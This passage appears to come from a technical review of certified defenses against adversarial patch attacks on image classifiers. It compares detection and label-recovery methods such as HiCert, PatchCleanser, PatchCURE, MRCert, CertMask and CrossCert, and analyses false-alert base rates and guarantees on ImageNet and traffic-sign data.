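Zhou and colleagues also tested HiCert against their attack, using 500 images from each of three datasets and patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide. They counted a defense as successful on an image if it detected every harmful version the attack produced. HiCert succeeded on more than 80% of images for every dataset and patch size.

For ImageNet, the reported defense success rates are 94% for HiCert at τ = 0.8, 67.2% for the strict agreement detector and 6.4% to 49.4% for PatchGuard++. The patch size for these figures is not stated, but it was probably 64 or 96 pixels. With 32-pixel patches, PatchGuard++ certifies at least 13.7% of ImageNet images at every threshold tested. No attack with a patch of that size can succeed on a certified image, so the defense success rate would be at least 13.7%, and the 6.4% figure must come from a larger patch.

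Across the three patch sizes, the strict agreement detector failed on 18.6% to 27.7% of CIFAR-100 images and on 6.8% to 18.8% of traffic signs.

The attacker in this test knew the classifier but not the defense. An attacker who knew HiCert's rules would also try to make the masked predictions agree with high confidence, and might succeed on more of the uncertified images. For 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, this could change the result only slightly, because HiCert at τ = 0.8 certifies 93.8% of all images, including mislabelled ones. The test is weaker evidence for larger patches, which leave more images uncertified.

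The success rate also takes no account of false alerts. The detector that always alerts would score 100% against any attack.

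## What false alerts cost in use, and the alternative of recovering the label

When attacks are rare, almost every alert is false. Suppose attackers patch one image in 10,000 and the strict agreement detector catches every attack. On ImageNet the detector alerts on 24.1% of clean images, so it raises about 2,400 false alerts for each true alert. Certified recovery avoids alerts by always returning a label, but with the same classifier and masks it certifies fewer images.

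### What an alert means when attacks are rare

If attackers patch a share *b* of all images, and the detector alerts on all of those and on a share *a* of clean images, the probability that an alert is true is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *a*).

For *b* = 0.0001 and *a* = 0.241, this is 0.04%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that when attacks are rare, the usefulness of an intrusion detector, which looks for break-ins to computer systems, depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms.

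The table shows the calculation for three detectors that share one ImageNet classifier. None of them is certain to catch every attack, so the last two columns use the share of images with a certificate against wrong labels. This share is the minimum proportion of attacks the detector catches if attackers choose images at random.

| Detector | Alerts on clean images | False alerts per attack, if it catches all | Minimum share of attacks caught | False alerts per attack caught, at that minimum |
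|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 0.8% | 80 | 42.4% | 190 |
| Strict agreement | 24.1% | 2,410 | 69.3% | 3,480 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 56.5% | 5,650 | 93.8% | 6,020 |

An alert from the strict agreement detector raises the probability of an attack about fourfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,400. An alert from HiCert less than doubles it. For half of all alerts to be true, a detector could alert on only one clean image in 10,000. PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.9 still alerts on about 20 in 10,000, and it certifies only 13.7% of images.

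An easier classification task reduces false alerts, but not enough. In the CrossCert paper, Zhou and colleagues ran ViP on CIFAR-10 with patches covering 2.4% of the image and measured a raw clean accuracy of 98.7% and a certified accuracy of 94.7%. That 4-point difference alone amounts to 400 false alerts per attack.

These ratios depend on the assumed attack rate. At a checkpoint where one item in 100 is a disguised weapon, the strict agreement detector would raise 24 false alerts per attack.

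Some alerts on clean images are useful because the classifier has mislabeled the image. This is true of about 1,090 of the strict agreement detector's 2,410 alerts on clean images. If those 1,090 do no net harm, the detector is worthwhile when a missed attack does at least 1,320 times as much harm as withholding one correct label. For HiCert at τ = 0.8, a missed attack must do about 4,000 times as much harm.

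Ordinary mistakes also outnumber successful attacks. In the same 10,000 images, the strict agreement detector gives a wrong label without an alert for about 660 clean images and, on average, at most 0.3 attacked ones.

### Alerts from a camera

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If frames triggered alerts as often as ImageNet photographs do, the strict agreement detector would raise 26,000 alerts an hour, or seven a second.

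Acting only when five frames in a row trigger an alert would cut false alerts from 24.1% to 0.08% if the frames were independent, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. A mask that hides the symbol on a road sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. If neither the camera nor the scene moves, the result is the same for all five frames and the rate stays at 24.1%. With a moving camera, the rate would be somewhere between these two figures.

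The remedy also weakens the guarantee, because the attacker now needs only one frame without an alert to avoid the alarm. A patch that causes a wrong label in all five frames is certain to set off the alarm only if all five have certificates. With independent frames and a certified accuracy of 69.3%, all five would have certificates 16% of the time.

Counting signs makes more sense than counting frames, since a patch stays on its sign in every frame. On German traffic signs, the strict agreement detector alerts on roughly a quarter of clean images. A car that passes 100 signs an hour, and checks one frame of each, would get about 25 false alerts an hour. If one sign in 10,000 carried a patch, the car would pass one every 100 hours, after about 2,500 false alerts.

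Xiang and colleagues suggest running PatchCleanser on only some frames of a video to save time. For a detector, this would reduce the number of alerts, but not the ratio of false alerts to true ones.

### Forced alerts and the fallback

An attacker may want to cause an alert. A patch needs to change only one masked prediction to trigger the strict agreement detector, and a certificate does not prevent this. A sticker could keep a system from reading a stop sign for as long as it stayed on the sign. Security then depends on what the system does after an alert.

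The CrossCert paper mentions two fallbacks, discarding the image or passing it on with the warning. If an attacker wants to hide a stop sign, discarding the image does that for them. Braking after every alert would let anyone stop traffic with a sticker. A person can look at the image, but an alert forced by an attacker arrives among thousands of false ones, so that person has good reason to dismiss it.

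In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues object that some systems, such as fully autonomous cars, have no person to take over. In their later survey, they ask whether a vehicle could turn to depth measurements when it cannot certify what its camera sees. This would help only if the same object could not fool both sensors.

Huang and colleagues reply that warning the user may be more reasonable than making an imprecise prediction. Their example is a driving assistant, which has a driver to warn, so the reply does not resolve the objection about driverless cars. Their argument was also stronger when they made it, because the recovery method they cite certified only 26.0% of ImageNet images.

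The PatchCensor paper presents small objects as a particular strength of detection. On the shrunken CIFAR-10 pictures, PatchCensor certified far more images than the recovery method De-randomized Smoothing, which votes among small pieces of the image, most of which miss a small object entirely. PatchCleanser classifies nearly the whole image each time, so the result does not directly apply to it.

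Tests on traffic signs give more direct evidence that recovery can fail. Saxena and colleagues attacked two ordinarily trained classifiers with real patches, which cut their accuracy to 76.1% and 76.6%. Adding PatchCleanser lowered accuracy further, to 72.8% and 74.6%, because the classifiers often mislabelled masked signs. PatchCleanser gives no warning when this happens. With classifiers trained on masked images, its accuracy under attack rose to 80.9% and 85.7%. The patches targeted the undefended classifiers, so an attacker who also targeted PatchCleanser might do more damage.

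### How PatchCleanser recovers a label

PatchCleanser begins like a detector and uses a second round of masks to settle disagreements.

1. It applies each mask in turn. If all the masked predictions agree, it outputs that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each masked copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If all these two-mask predictions match the copy's own label, it outputs that label.
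3. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

In the earlier example with nine masks, the classifier labelled the patched photograph "ship" under the top right mask and "truck" under the other eight. PatchCleanser adds each of the nine masks in turn to the "ship" copy. The top right mask already hides the patch, so the attacker cannot influence any of these predictions. If all nine are "ship", PatchCleanser outputs "ship".

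If the classifier labels an image correctly under every pair of masks, the image is certified, and none of the three steps can output a wrong label.

- Step 1 cannot, because one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label. If all the predictions agree, they agree on that label.
- Step 2 cannot, because some second mask hides the patch whatever the first mask was. That prediction is correct, so it contradicts a wrong minority label.
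- Step 3 cannot, because if the majority is wrong, the copy whose mask hides the patch is in the minority. It passes the test in step 2, so PatchCleanser never reaches step 3.

### What equal detection and recovery figures promise

For a recovery defense, a certified accuracy of 62% means that at least 62% of the test images would get the correct label even if an attacker patched every one of them. The same figure for a detection defense does not guarantee any correct labels under attack, because an attacker might force an alert on every image.

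Xiang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% for PatchCleanser on ImageNet, with 2% patches. The next table compares PatchCleanser with the strict agreement detector. Both use the same type of transformer and the same 36 masks.

| Per 1,000 images | Strict agreement detector | PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images given a correct label | 743 | 839 |
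| Correct labels withheld by an alert | 105 | 0 |
| Images certified | 743, for a correct label or an alert | 621, for a correct label |

Of the 1,000 images, the detector certifies 122 more than PatchCleanser but correctly labels 96 fewer when there is no attack. If attackers patch one image in 10,000, chosen at random, the detector loses roughly 7,900 correct labels for each additional attack it is certain to stop. However, it also withholds some of the classifier's ordinary mistakes, whereas PatchCleanser outputs a wrong label for 161 of the clean images.

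If the user can tolerate only a few false alerts, the detector loses its advantage. At a clean accuracy near 84%, both defenses certify about 60% of images, but the detector's guarantee is weaker.

For large patches, detection has higher certified accuracy than label recovery but lower clean accuracy. When patches are 112 pixels wide and cover a quarter of the image, PatchCleanser, which recovers the label, certifies only 20.5% of ImageNet images but labels more than 80% of clean images correctly. The strict agreement detector with an MAE scores 47.0% on both measures.

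Recovery is a stronger guarantee than detection and harder to certify, but a method with a better classifier can still certify it for more images. On CIFAR-10 with 2.4% patches, PatchCleanser certifies recovery for 89.1% of images, while PatchCensor certifies detection for 88.3%, even after further training.

### Recovery since PatchCleanser

PatchCleanser's main drawback is speed. With 36 masks it takes 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image. A faster setting takes 79 milliseconds but certifies only 44.3%.

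*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by masking features partway through the network. The first part of the network runs only once and, as in PatchGuard++, computes features that each depend on a small region of the image. PatchCURE then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to these features, so only the remaining layers run repeatedly. Masking earlier in the network usually raises accuracy but takes more time. If the masking is applied to the image itself, PatchCURE is the same as PatchCleanser. At its fastest setting, it runs about as fast as an undefended transformer, and its certified accuracy is over 18 points higher than that of earlier defenses of similar speed.

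*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher certified accuracy, 75.5%, from a single round of masking. The method arranges the masks so that each allowed patch is hidden by six of them, then takes a vote among the masked predictions. If the predictions disagree, a label with exactly six votes wins, or the most common label if there is no such label.

The paper's four theorems concern how many masks cover each patch. None proves that the vote returns the correct label, and under the usual threat model it may not. Suppose the six predictions made with the patch hidden are all "ship". An attacker who controls the other predictions can make one of them "ship" and the rest "truck". "Ship" then has seven votes and no label has exactly six, so "truck" wins as the most common label.

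The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. It is close to the 74.3% that the strict agreement detector certifies with the same type of transformer, so it may come from a test with single masks, which would support a claim about detection. The saving in computation is also doubtful, because for 2% patches the paper's formula gives 1,176 masked copies, compared with 666 different one-mask and two-mask copies for PatchCleanser with 36 masks.

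The next table lists recovery results on ImageNet with 2% patches. The PatchCURE figures come from a rerun in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes its own recovery method.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | correct label |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | correct label |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | correct label |
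| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | no proof for the vote |

### Whether a user can trust a recovered label

MRCert addresses a limit on what users can learn from PatchCleanser and PatchCURE. In use, nobody knows the true label, so the natural check is whether all the two-mask predictions match the label predicted for the unmasked image. If a patch has changed that label, this check always fails for a certified image, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label. PatchCleanser then returns the correct label but cannot confirm that it is correct.

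MRCert tests combinations of up to four masks, which lets it confirm some labels on attacked images. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE labelled 62.2% of the patched images correctly and MRCert 49.0%, but MRCert confirmed the label for 24.8% of the images, while PatchCURE confirmed none. For 15.6% of clean test images, MRCert guarantees that it will label every patched version correctly and confirm that label.

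### How CrossCert combines the two guarantees

Running a detector alongside PatchCleanser does not combine their benefits. PatchCleanser starts its second round only when masked predictions disagree, and the strict agreement detector alerts whenever they do. Each label the second round recovered would therefore come with an alert.

CrossCert avoids this by checking PatchCleanser's label against that of a second recovery method, so a second round of masking does not by itself cause an alert. Zhou and colleagues report separate figures for detection, recovery and recovery without an alert. Each guarantee includes the weaker ones, so subtracting one figure from another gives the share of test images that have the weaker guarantee but not the stronger one. The table shows these shares for ImageNet with 2% patches.

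| Strongest guarantee for every patched version | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Correct label and no alert | 39.5% |
| Correct label, possibly with an alert | 18.3% |
| Correct label or an alert | 5.3% |
| None, although the clean label is correct | 18.6% |
| None counted, because the clean label is wrong | 18.2% |

Only the first group is safe from forced alerts. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an unstaffed passport counter, which should recognise a traveller without calling for help even if the traveller's face is partly covered. An attacker can still trigger an alert on an image in the second group, but the label will be correct. The user cannot tell which group an image belongs to, so a fallback that discards every label with an alert would discard these correct labels too.
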